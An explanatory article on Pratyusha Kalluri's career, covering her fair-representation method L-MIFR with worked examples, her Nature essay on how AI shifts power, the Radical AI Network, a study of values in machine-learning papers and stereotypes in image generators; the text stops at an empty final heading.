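# Pratyusha Kalluri: education, research and public work, from MIT computer science to Stanford AI

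## Training at MIT and Stanford, and a method for fair representations (2016 to 2019)

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri is a computer scientist who studies and writes about how artificial intelligence changes who holds power. She trained at MIT, took her doctorate at Stanford, and is best known for a short 2020 essay in *Nature* arguing that people should ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair. According to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Pratyusha Kalluri*, her work aims to offer communities "maps" for understanding these technologies and for dismantling or transforming them. Her early papers are ordinary technical computer science, and the main one is about fairness.

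### Education, advisers and funding

Kalluri finished her bachelor's degree in computer science at MIT in 2016. She names Patrick Winston as her MIT adviser on an early homepage. Winston directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997 and, according to MIT News' *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*, led a group that built programs to understand stories. Kalluri's first undergraduate projects were medical. MIT News' *Three MIT alumni win 2017 Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowships* mentions an algorithm for finding the gene pathway changes behind breast cancer and a device that automated listening with a stethoscope.

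After MIT, Kalluri was a visiting researcher under Pablo Gervás at the Complutense University of Madrid, a stay she dates to 2017. Gervás works on computational creativity, language processing and the role of narrative in human communication. The visit led to her first publication, *Affinity-based Interpretation of Triangle Social Scenarios*, written with Gervás. It presents a program that reads very short social scenes in which two triangles and a circle argue, hug or leave the room. For each pair of characters, the program keeps three probabilities, for an unpleasant, a neutral and a pleasant relationship. All three start at one third, and each action shifts them according to a small hand-written lexicon, with recent actions counting for more. The program then picks the likelier of two explanations of the scene. It got 59 of 80 questions right and 8 wrong, and could not choose on the other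 13. An earlier solver by another researcher got 71 right but needed 252 hand-written axioms.

Kalluri began her doctorate in the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 2017 with Stefano Ermon and Dan Jurafsky as her advisers. Ermon works on generative models, which learn the patterns in a dataset well enough to produce new examples. Jurafsky works on natural language processing, the analysis of human language by computer. In a 2019 interview published by the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships (*PhD Student Pratyusha Kalluri Looks Back At The Fellowship*), she described her research as "discovering and creating conceptual reasoning inside machine learning models" and said she was spending that summer on the Clarity Team at OpenAI.

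Three fellowships supported this work. In 2017 Kalluri won the Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowship, for immigrants and children of immigrants. According to MIT News, it is worth up to $90,000 and went to 30 of 1,775 applicants. In May 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy chose her for its AI fellowship, in a class of eight selected from more than 175 applicants. Open Philanthropy set aside about $2,325,000 over five years for the whole class, as part of its funding on potential risks from advanced AI (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Kalluri also lists a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation but gives no year.

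She also co-led Stanford Inclusion in AI and had begun to speak publicly about the ethics of the field. In one 2018 talk with Alvaro Bedoya, she discussed how surveillance has long fallen hardest on marginalized communities.

### Why deleting a column does not work

A machine-learning model usually turns a record, such as a loan application or a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation, then predicts from that list.

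A sensitive attribute is a property of a person, such as sex or age, on which a decision should not depend. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) note in a footnote to *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* that deleting the attribute from the data may not be enough, because the remaining data may still contain information about it. For example, a census record with no entry for sex still lists occupation and working hours, and may identify the person as a wife. A model trained to predict income will use those entries, so it can treat men and women differently even when the data has no column for sex.

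A fair representation keeps useful information about a person while revealing little about a sensitive attribute, such as sex. It is appealing because someone can build it once and then pass it on. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considers a data owner who passes data to third parties with unknown aims. If the representation reveals almost nothing about sex, it should not matter much what those parties do with it. The survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that this benefit depends critically on how completely the link to the attribute has been removed, which is hard for an auditor to certify.

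### The objective, with a worked example

Song and Kalluri contributed equally to the paper; the other authors are Aditya Grover, Shengjia Zhao and Ermon. They presented it in 2019 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. Their complaint about existing methods was that the user had no direct way to say how much unfairness was acceptable. Their own objective has that number in it:

$$\max_{\phi}\; I(x;z\mid u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(z;u)<\epsilon$$

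Here $x$ is the record, $u$ the sensitive attribute, $z$ the representation, and $\phi$ the adjustable parameters of the network that produces $z$. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another, and is zero when you learn nothing. The network should keep as much information about the record in $z$ as it can, while keeping the information $z$ contains about the attribute under the limit $\epsilon$. The bar in the first term means "given that $u$ is known", so information that only restates the attribute adds nothing to the score.

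Take two groups of equal size and a representation that is a single bit. The bit equals 1 for 70% of group A and for 30% of group B. Across everybody it is 1 half the time, which makes it as unpredictable as a fair coin: one full bit of uncertainty. For someone who knows the group, it is a 70/30 coin, with uncertainty

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx 0.88\text{ bits}.$$

Knowing the group removes the difference, about 0.12 bits, and that is the mutual information.

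Although this value looks very small on a scale from zero to one, a lender who approves everyone whose bit is 1 approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

### Making it computable

Nobody can calculate either term of the objective exactly for real data, because each requires averaging over all the records that could have produced a given $z$. Song and colleagues replace both terms with bounds they can estimate from samples.

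They need a lower bound for usefulness. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the record from $z$ and $u$. The higher the probability it assigns to the true record, the more information about the record $z$ must contain.

They need an upper bound on leakage and offer two. The first, $C_1$, measures how far each record's representation is from one distribution fixed for all records. It is an upper bound on the leakage, but also on everything else $z$ carries about the record, so tightening it removes useful information too.

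The second, $C_2$, uses an adversary, a network that learns to predict $u$ from $z$. The score is how much better it does than someone who knows only the sizes of the groups:

$$C_2=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\psi(u\mid z)-\log p(u)\right]$$

where $p_\psi(u\mid z)$ is the probability the adversary gives to the person's actual group. This leaves much more room for useful information, but it bounds the leak only if the adversary is as good as any adversary could be. In the one-bit example, the best possible adversary answers "70% group A" when it sees a 1, and scores the full 0.12 bits. A poorly trained one that answers "60%" scores 0.09. With a limit of 0.1 bits, training would accept the representation, though the real leak is over the limit. The authors state the general version of this: the true leak can exceed the measured one by as much as the adversary falls short of the optimum. In practice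 no one knows how much that is.

To enforce the limits, they use Lagrange multipliers, adjustable weights on each constraint:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\; R+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\lambda_i\,(C_i-\epsilon_i)$$

$R$ is the reconstruction error, the sum runs over the two constraints, and $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the decoder and the adversary. Training alternates between updating the encoder and decoder to reduce the total and updating the adversary to predict the attribute better. The weights then change too. While $C_2$ is above $\epsilon_2$, its weight $\lambda_2$ rises, which increases the penalty until the encoder discards some information. Once $C_2$ drops below the limit, the weight falls. The paper proves that this max-min problem has the same optimum as the original constrained one, but only for an idealized search over all probability distributions.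 For actual neural networks, the evidence is that the method worked in the experiments. A limit can also be too tight for a network of a given size to meet.

This set-up also includes several earlier methods as approximate special cases. When the two weights are fixed, $\epsilon$ only adds a constant, so it drops out of the optimization. The methods of Zemel and colleagues (2013), Edwards and Storkey (2015) and Madras and colleagues then correspond to $\lambda_1=0$ with some fixed $\lambda_2$, and that of Louizos and colleagues (2015) to $\lambda_1=1$. The match is approximate because those methods measure unfairness between two groups only. Someone using any of them has to guess a weight, train, measure the unfairness and try again. Song and colleagues call the fixed-weight family MIFR and their own version, which learns the weights, L-MIFR.

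### What the experiments found

They tested on three standard datasets. German has credit records for 1,000 people, and the sensitive attribute is whether their age is above or below a threshold. Adult has data on more than 40,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Health has more than 60,000 patients, and its sensitive attribute combines nine age bands with two genders to form 18 groups, so methods that compare two groups cannot be used on it. They trained the encoder without the prediction task. A separate classifier, standing in for the unknown third party, received only the representations, which had ten numbers per person for German and Adult and thirty for Health.

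Mutual information tracked the usual measures. Representations that contained more information about the attribute gave larger differences in outcome between groups, and those that kept more information about the record gave better predictions. The baseline, principal component analysis, is a standard way to compress data that takes no account of fairness. It predicted slightly better than L-MIFR but was much less fair. With L-MIFR, the measured constraints stayed under their limits across the settings the researchers tried. Raising the limit clearly widened the outcome gap on Adult, but the effect was hard to see on German because the gap was tiny to begin with.

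To find a good fixed-weight model, the researchers trained 25 configurations, while L-MIFR needed one run and produced more informative representations. This 25-fold reduction in computation applies only to a user who wants a single limit. Fixed-weight training ignores $\epsilon$, so the same 25 models can be reused for another limit, but L-MIFR has to be trained again. In a second comparison, the researchers imposed three definitions of fairness at once and tuned the fixed weights by doubling each one until its constraint held, which took 12 times as much computation as L-MIFR.

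The three definitions are demographic parity (groups get positive decisions at equal rates), equalized odds (equal rates among people with the same true outcome) and equalized opportunity (equal rates among those whose true outcome is positive). An appendix sets L-MIFR against LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues, which trains for one definition at a time. These are the gaps on Adult, where lower is fairer:

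| Method | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Equalized opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MIFR | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| LAFTR, trained for parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| LAFTR, trained for odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| LAFTR, trained for opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

In every column, L-MIFR comes second to the LAFTR model trained for that column's definition of fairness. That makes it a decent choice for a user who cares about several definitions, but not for one who cares about a single definition. The comparison is a bit loose because L-MIFR's representations went to a simpler classifier. In a direct test on parity alone, with the prediction task added to training, fixed-weight MIFR and LAFTR nearly tied. MIFR reached 82.9% accuracy with a gap of 0.037, and LAFTR reached 82.1% with a gap of 0.029.

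In the run with three definitions, the limit on $C_1$ was 10, and the representation nearly reached it (9.95). But an attribute with two values can never leak more than one bit, so a limit of 10 gives no useful guarantee. The adversarial constraints, which have no firm guarantee, provided all the real control over leakage.

### How the guarantee held up

In 2019 the link between mutual information and unequal outcomes rested on intuition and supportive plots. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved that a cap on $I(z;u)$ also caps the demographic parity gap of any decision rule that uses only $z$, and that lowering the first cap lowers the second. The theorem justifies limiting mutual information, but even a low cap can allow a large gap. For two groups of equal size, the one-bit code above is the worst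 case, so 0.12 bits permits a gap of up to 40 points, 0.1 bits up to about 37, and 0.01 bits up to about 12.

Gupta and colleagues rated MIFR's guarantee "weak" and its control over parity "heuristic", because one of its bounds is very loose and the other depends on an adversary. They also scored each method on the whole trade-off between accuracy and parity, with a maximum score of 1. MIFR got 0.251 on Adult and 0.202 on Health, against 0.307 and 0.319 for their own method. MIFR was competitive on Adult when the user demanded small gaps, but fell behind when the user allowed larger ones. Although Gupta and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, this pattern fits the mathematics, as one would expect it if $C_1$ was throwing away useful information. MIFR still beat the other four earlier methods on Adult, and the three of them that could run on Health.

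A harder problem is that all these bounds are estimated from the data at hand. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, trained L-MIFR and five other earlier methods 20 times each on different random samples, after tuning them to keep the parity gap under a chosen limit on validation data. On fresh test data L-MIFR often exceeded the limit, and it did so more often when the downstream classifier was trained to recover the sensitive attribute. The test is somewhat unfair to L-MIFR, which limits information and does not guarantee any parity gap. But the method of Gupta and colleagues failed in the same way despite its theorem, which concerns the true mutual information and so does not help much if the estimate is too low.

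Newer methods try to account for that error. *FARE* (2022) restricts the kind of representation the encoder can produce, which lets it compute a certificate, an upper bound on the unfairness of any later classifier. Accuracy was at most 1.5% lower than with a model that ignores fairness. Luo and colleagues found those certificates valid but loose, often several times the limit a user wanted. Their own method holds back a tenth of the training data, runs an adversary on it, and computes a statistical upper bound on the gap. If the bound is over the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a representation. The method met its target of at most 10% violations on every dataset. However, the proof assumes an optimal adversary, and in practice the adversary is another trained network, so the method reduces the weakness of $C_2$ but doesn't remove it.

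### What the method leaves to whoever sets the limit

Song and colleagues describe their constraints as "interpretable by non-expert users". This seems optimistic, because few people would guess that 0.12 bits can mean a 40-point gap in loan approvals. The paper also gives its limits without units. Since 0.12 bits is 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a limit of 0.1 would reject the one-bit code if measured in bits but admit it if measured in nats. A careful user could try several limits and check the resulting gaps, as Song and colleagues did on the Adult dataset. With limits of 0.1, the parity gap there was only about 6 points, but that classifier was built to predict income, not gender.

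Before choosing the number, somebody has to decide which attributes count as sensitive and which definition of fairness to apply, since in general the definitions cannot all hold at once. Demographic parity has well-known faults. Gupta and colleagues repeat an older objection that an employer could satisfy it by hiring the qualified candidates from one group and an equal number at random from the other. They add that mathematically attractive definitions can create a false sense of security.

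In the paper's motivating scenario, the data owner makes these choices, and the buyers are outside vendors. The people in the records don't choose the limit or the use.

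## Founding the Radical AI Network and asking how AI shifts power (2019 to 2020)

In 2019, the year Kalluri presented her fairness method, she also gave talks on what such research does for the people it concerns. Queer in AI, a group for queer researchers, hosted her talk at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, on how work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics affects queer people. Later that year she spoke at NeurIPS, another of the largest. Her list of *Highlighted talks* gives the title as "Thoughts on how machine learning shifts power", which is also the theme of her best-known essay, published at least half a year later.

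### The Radical AI Network

Around mid-2019, Kalluri and several colleagues, whom she doesn't name in her essay, created the Radical AI Network, a decentralized group of AI researchers. One organizer was Raphael Gontijo Lopes, a Google Brain researcher and a founder of Queer in AI. Lopes was already using the phrase "radical AI" in a June article from Georgia Tech (2019), which quotes him praising those who do research on "fairness and justice in AI and radical AI".

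The network took its definition of "radical" from the Black feminist scholar Angela Davis, who said that the word simply means "grasping things at the root". Its members saw unequal power as the root problem and biased data as one of its effects. They wanted to listen to people harmed by AI and to argue for "anti-oppressive technologies".

It is less clear what the network did in practice. Kalluri mentions a 2020 workshop at which she and colleagues asked a diverse group to share their dreams for AI. Participants described systems that serve the needs of the people in the data and let them opt out freely. This was probably "Exploring the Present and Dreaming up Radical Futures", a session at that year's FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Lopes and Elliot Creager helped to run the session. Creager had co-written LAFTR, the main rival to Kalluri's fairness method.

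The network's name varied slightly. In May 2020, a biography in Scientific American credited Kalluri with co-creating the "Radical AI Project" and co-organizing the "Radical AI Community". The Radical AI podcast is a separate project, hosted by Dylan Doyle-Burke and Jessie J Smith, according to AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2022). The network began with an answer to what "radical" means, whereas the answer on the podcast's website, Radical AI, is "We're on a mission to find out".

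It is unclear whether the network still exists. Organizers' biographies for a December 2020 workshop mention it. Kalluri's current biography from the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships does not, although it says she still helps create gatherings where communities "at the margins" explore how to take back power.

### Four questions about pandemic technology

In the spring of 2020, programmers rushed to build contact-tracing apps, risk scores and tools for enforcing quarantines. Kalluri and other Stanford researchers, including Sanjana Srivastava, responded on 18 May with an article in Scientific American, *If We're Not Careful, Tech Could Hurt the Fight against COVID-19*. They asked anyone planning such a project four questions. Are you listening to experts and vulnerable communities? Can you join an existing effort? Can your technology do what you say it will? And how does it shift power?

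Under the last question, they asked who gains power and who loses it, whether people give meaningful consent to data collection, and who can see the data afterwards. They were especially worried about tools that help governments expand surveillance, because governments rarely give up such powers.

Under their rule, a builder who can't answer all four questions with confidence should close the project and help in some other way, such as donating blood or distributing food. Taken literally, this would also have stopped a lot of useful work, since few people could be confident of their answers two months into the pandemic, but it does put the burden of proof on the builder.

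### The argument of the *Nature* essay

*Nature* published the essay, *Don't ask if AI is good or fair*, on 9 July 2020, three days before that year's ICML, on a single page in a section for personal views. Kalluri (2020) begins by arguing that "fair" and "good" are "infinitely spacious words" that anyone can make fit any AI system. Her own fairness paper supports this, since the model that was fairest by one definition was least fair by another.

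She then argues that AI researchers overwhelmingly try to give accurate information to decision makers, such as police forces, marketers, hospitals and employers. Very little of their work, she says, serves "data subjects", her term for both the people a system tracks, often without consent, and the workers who label its training images, usually for meagre pay. She argues that data subjects need ways to investigate, contest, influence or even dismantle a system. Her example of such work is Our Data Bodies, an advocacy group that develops ways for people to protect their personal data when they deal with US housing and child-protection services. She gives no figures in the essay for how rare this work is, so the claim rests on her knowledge of the field.

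If most research serves decision makers, better research gives them more power, whatever their aims. An oppressive police force can do more harm with a more accurate face-recognition system. Only institutions that are already powerful can pay to train the largest systems, which adds to their advantage. In her view, pledges of fairness and transparency do not change this much, because the institutions making them keep control. She grants that "fair" systems sometimes reduce harm, but says that at worst they are "ethics-washing".

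Kalluri counts herself among the researchers who spend their days on "mathematically beautiful and useful systems" and have trouble seeing what these do to other people. She asks for several changes:

- Researchers should restrict their relationships with powerful institutions that benefit from monitoring people.
- They should listen to, cite and work with the communities that surveillance has hurt most, often women and people who are Black, Indigenous, LGBT+, poor or disabled.
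- Conferences and research institutions should give members of these communities prominent speaking slots, space, funding and leadership roles.
- Funders and publishers should require applicants and authors to discuss how their research shifts power, and should assess what they write.

The last of these is the easiest to adopt and probably the easiest to satisfy with boilerplate. Restricting ties would be much harder, because researchers would have to give up money, data and jobs.

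### Applying the question to face recognition

Suppose, with invented numbers, that police scan 10,000 faces at a demonstration and compare them with a watchlist. Half the crowd is in group A and half is in group B. The old system wrongly flags 10 people from A and 50 from B, and it recognizes 60% of the people present who are on the list. A new version wrongly flags 5 people from each group and recognizes 95%.

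The old system would fail a fairness test that compares error rates between groups, and the new one would pass. The test detects an important improvement, since 50 fewer innocent people face a police stop.

Kalluri asks what the police can do now that they couldn't do before. They can identify nearly everyone on the list who attends a protest. Whether that is acceptable depends on who drew up the list, and on whether the people on it can find out and object. Most of the public would accept the change if the list named people wanted for murder. But if it names protest organizers, the improved accuracy is what makes the system dangerous, and comparing error rates between A and B will not reveal this.

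The two tests can also conflict in the other direction. A free tool that helps tenants spot illegal terms in a lease, but works better in English than in Spanish, would fail the fairness test. Yet it would still shift power from landlords to tenants, though unevenly. So the power question doesn't replace the fairness test. Kalluri can defensibly call the power question "deeper", but the "don't ask" in her title goes further than her argument.

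### Is "power" any clearer than "fair"?

Kalluri criticizes spacious words but never defines power in the essay or explains how to measure it, which leaves the term open to the same criticism. A face-recognition company could say that it shifts power to victims of crime, and an advertiser could say that it empowers shoppers.

Some of the missing content is in the COVID-19 article, whose questions about consent, access and government surveillance have fairly definite answers. The philosopher Seth Lazar provides a definition of power in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He says that A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires, but B can't do the same to A. He measures power by degree (how strong the effects are), scope (how much of B's life they touch) and concentration (how many people A has power over). In the face-recognition example, degree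 rises because a person on the list is much more likely to be caught. Scope rises if that person now has to reconsider protesting, and concentration rises if one operator can watch the whole crowd.

Others have worked on the same gap. DeVrio and colleagues (2024) sort people's responses to harmful algorithms into protecting themselves, pressuring those in control, and strengthening their capacity to do either. One could ask whether a new system makes these responses easier or harder. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) charts transfers of power among people, the state, companies and AI systems.

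This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't produce a number. Nobody has a numerical way to compare a small power over millions of people with a large power over a few. Fairness measures do produce numbers, but someone still has to choose the measure, so the difference in rigour is smaller than it looks.

### When a shift of power is justified

Software that helps a tax office find income that rich people have hidden abroad shifts power to the state, and many people would welcome it. The essay gives no test for distinguishing this case from the watchlist of protest organizers. Kalluri clearly wants power to move towards marginalized people, but the direction of the shift is not always enough to judge a system.

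Contact tracing illustrates this difficulty. Google and Apple controlled the software that tracing apps needed on their phones, and they allowed only a decentralized design. According to Lazar, this protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing done by health workers. Anyone who mainly fears government surveillance, as Kalluri and her co-authors did, might welcome that design, but it also meant that two companies had decided for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health. Lazar thinks this decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies weighed the two correctly. In *AI reflections in 2020*, a collection of short interviews in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt said he was disappointed by how quickly people had dismissed public health interests in the name of privacy.

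Lazar's chapter offers a test for judging the use of power, which the essay lacks. He writes that power "is not necessarily bad", but that those who use it must meet three standards: they must use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures (including a chance for people to contest decisions), and have the authority to use it. A benevolent company can meet the first standard and fail the other two. Lazar credits a number of scholars with turning attention from fairness to power, but he does not name Kalluri among them or cite her. His chapter reads as a next step after her question, though he seems to have reached it independently.

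A one-page essay need not settle the question it raises, and Kalluri's does contain part of Lazar's answer, since data subjects who can contest or dismantle a system have a form of due process. Kalluri and Lazar differ more on who should decide. Kalluri wants impacted communities at the centre of AI research, helping to create the systems. Lazar replies to proposals of this general kind that consultation is not enough while the company keeps the final decision, which he would prefer democratic institutions to make. His preference seems right for a system that governs a whole population, since members of "the community" may disagree and someone has to choose who speaks for them. But democratic majorities have also voted for plenty of surveillance of minorities, which is a reason to want both community involvement and democratic control.

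### Accuracy can help the people judged

Some data subjects want accurate systems, such as a patient whose scan goes through a cancer-detection system or an innocent person at the demonstration. Kalluri does not deny this. She claims that accurate systems "are not good for everyone", and her example is about exploitative companies and oppressive police. Her claim holds under those conditions, but there are plenty of other cases in which improving accuracy is good.

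The essay also dates from before the public used chatbots, and its data subjects are people on whom somebody else uses AI. Lazar points out that language models could greatly empower people who can't afford professional advice, a shift of power that the essay barely covers. He adds that AI has so far mostly empowered people who were already privileged.

A more practical worry is whether researchers can work in this way at all. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid (2020), in *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration*, are sympathetic to radical AI but report that it often meets scepticism, partly because of its long timescales and abstract ideas. They think gaps in key infrastructure prevent wider adoption.

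### Who took up the question

Ali Alkhatib, then a fellow at the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics, took up Kalluri's question early. In a 2021 paper, he compares large algorithmic systems to sprawling state bureaucracies that punish whoever does not fit their records. According to VentureBeat, his proposed remedies include following Kalluri's advice to ask about power, and he also stresses refusing to take part in unjust systems. Anna Jobin came to the question after reviewing 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and finding that they seemed to agree but differed on what their principles meant. In the *Nature Machine Intelligence* collection, she cites Kalluri for the view that people should focus less on fairness and "AI for good" and more on differences in power.

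In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) describe a compliance toolkit for companies whose products count as high-risk under the European Union's AI law. They quote the title of Kalluri's essay as a maxim in a section called "From bias to power", because they believe that "bias" has too many mathematical definitions to guide engineers and that a system can do harm even when free of bias and error. Product managers using the toolkit are asked to justify building an AI system at all, which goes beyond the law.

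This does use her idea, but in an odd way, because Kalluri wanted researchers to keep their distance from powerful institutions, and here the companies examine their own power and make the final decisions. A manager might well drop a bad project as a result, but seems less likely to conclude that the company itself has too much power.

Her broader criticism of fairness work is still common among scholars outside computer science. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review comparing software engineering with the human sciences, found ten humanities articles arguing that technical fairness practices reproduce the hierarchies they are supposed to address.

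### The Resistance AI Workshop

Kalluri had a chance to try some of her own proposals on 11 December 2020, when she and 15 other organizers held the Resistance AI Workshop online during NeurIPS. The organizers, who again included Lopes and Creager, wanted to examine how AI shifts power and how to build systems that shift it "to the people". They complained that NeurIPS had never had a venue devoted to this. The workshop's abstract on the NeurIPS website repeats the Angela Davis line that the Radical AI Network had used.

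The essay had asked conferences to give prominent slots to people they usually leave out, and the organizers committed to inviting only, or almost only, Black women and Indigenous people as speakers. The nine they announced in advance included Black in AI co-founders Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe, Inioluwa Deborah Raji of Mozilla, and Ashley Cordes, who chaired the culture and education committee of the Coquille Nation. The program ran for about ten hours, with livestreamed sessions and separate online rooms for interactive ones. Attendees had to register for NeurIPS, so the organizers planned to waive the fee for as many people as they could who would not otherwise come.

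Two of the organizers became regular collaborators of Kalluri's. William Agnew, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Washington and another founder of Queer in AI, joined her the following year on a NeurIPS panel called "Beyond Fairness in Machine Learning". Abeba Birhane, also a speaker, was a doctoral student in cognitive science at University College Dublin. Kalluri began a study with them of the values expressed in machine-learning papers, to collect the evidence that her essay had lacked. They first presented the study at the workshop.

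## Studies of research values and of bias in AI models (2020 to 2024)

Birhane, Kalluri, Dallas Card, Agnew, Ravit Dotan and Michelle Bao published the finished study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, at FAccT in June 2022. All six contributed equally. According to AIhub, the paper won one of the conference's two distinguished paper awards. It quantifies Kalluri's earlier claim in *Nature* that AI research mostly serves people who already have power.

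### How the team labelled 100 papers

In content analysis, researchers read documents line by line and label what each one says under agreed categories. Birhane and colleagues applied this method to 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose famous papers because these both reflect and shape what researchers in the field want. They defined a "value" as any property that researchers treat as desirable in machine-learning work.

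The team began with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights, so that they would not overlook them. They then read ten papers together, adding new values as they found them and arguing until everyone agreed. Next, they labelled the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of all 100 papers, more than 3,500 sentences, for 75 possible values. A claim that a method "learns faster", for example, counted towards efficiency. They also graded how well each paper tied its project to a need in society and whether it discussed possible harm, and they recorded where the authors worked and who funded the work.

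Two people labelled each of 40 papers, and they agreed on the values 87% of the time. Most values are absent from most texts, so much of this agreement could be chance. Two people who each ticked 7% of the boxes at random would also agree 87% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 for pure chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harm, so the findings on need and harm are more reliable than the exact percentages for values. Those percentages also changed between an earlier draft, in Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), and the published version. Performance rose from 87% of papers to 96% and novelty from 63% to 77%, but the six most common values stayed the same.

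### What the papers praised and left out

In the published figures, 96% of the 100 papers described performance as a strength, 89% generalization (working well on new data or tasks), 88% building on past work, 85% quantitative evidence, 84% efficiency and 77% novelty. Kalluri's fairness paper would have received several of these labels, including efficiency. None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

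Of the 100 papers, 68% mentioned no social need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% explained it somewhat, and 4% explained it as carefully as their technical claims. One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it in passing. The other 98 did not mention it, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video. All 100 predate the broader-impact statements that NeurIPS introduced in 2020, so a newer sample would probably contain many more mentions of harm, if only because authors had to include a statement.

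Company involvement grew quickly over the decade:

| Share of papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author at a company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a big tech company | 13% | 47% |
| Any company tie, including funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any big tech tie, including funding | 21% | 66% |

The share of influential papers with ties to universities fell to 81%, almost the same as the share with ties to companies. Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count by other researchers, which found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019. Companies were therefore more prominent among the influential papers than among all papers at these conferences.

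### Does praising performance concentrate power?

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field defines its top values in ways that concentrate power. Counting labels can't establish this, because nearly everyone who builds something wants it to work well. A tenants' group building software to check leases would want accuracy too. The argument therefore depends on how the papers define each value.

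Only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency valued needing few resources. Most treated an efficient method as a way to train larger models on the same hardware, which favours whoever has the most hardware. None offered evidence that efficiency helps communities with little computing power. Performance usually meant average accuracy with every test case counted equally, so a system that is right about everyone in a 95% majority and wrong about everyone else scores 95%. The usual tests also assume very large datasets, which few institutions can collect.

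These readings show that influential papers don't address who benefits, but not whether the research actually shifts power. A cheaper training method lets Google build a larger model, but once it is public it also lets a student build a small one, and nobody can tell from a paper's text which effect is bigger. The company figures don't settle this either, since companies may have hired people who would have written the same papers at a university. The team says only that the growing corporate presence is "consistent with" values that centralize power.

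The sample also limits what the study can show. Researchers who adapt an existing method to a hospital's needs may well publish in a medical journal, and their work is unlikely to be among the most cited papers at two conferences that favor new methods. Birhane and colleagues present their results as findings about these 100 papers and leave generalizing to later work. Read this way, the study is good evidence for half of Kalluri's claim, that leading researchers rarely write about the people their work affects. Testing the other half requires tracing how research is used, as she and some of the same colleagues later did with patents.

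In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten research values. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built word lists to detect each value. The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic labelling favours values that are easy to spot, and this probably applies here too.

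Jiang and colleagues found that researchers in computer architecture and operating systems emphasize performance, as machine learning researchers do, along with efficiency. This makes it harder to treat those words as specific to AI. But researchers in human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing talk less about efficiency and novelty and more about openness, which supports Birhane and colleagues' point that a field's values could be different. Jiang and colleagues leave comparing values with funding to future work, so the link to corporate power remains untested on this larger scale.

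### What an image generator draws when nobody mentions race

While the values study was under way, Kalluri also co-wrote the interpretability section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a large collaborative report from Stanford. The section discusses how far a foundation model and the systems adapted from it use the same internal components to make decisions.

Her next study of social effects examined text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues mainly tested Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. They presented the paper at FAccT in 2023.

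One of their prompts was "A photo of the face of a software developer". They ran it 100 times and classified the faces using CLIP, the part of Stable Diffusion that links words to images by turning both into representations. They fed CLIP photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the representations for each group. They then assigned each generated face to the group whose average was closest to the face's own representation.

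By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in US labour statistics. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, but the model made most cooks non-white and most chefs white. So the model was not just exaggerating real proportions, and Bianchi and colleagues think its images reflected the prestige of each job.

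Other neutral prompts gave similar results. "A poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown men with beards. Images of objects were also skewed. When the prompt named no place, 99% of front doors looked most like those the model generated with "in North America" added to the prompt.

The percentages are approximate because CLIP, which classified the images, is part of the system that generated them. It also used only three racial categories, so it assigned even faces that a person would find ambiguous to one of them. These limitations are probably too small to explain a gap between 99% and 56%.

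### Asking for something else

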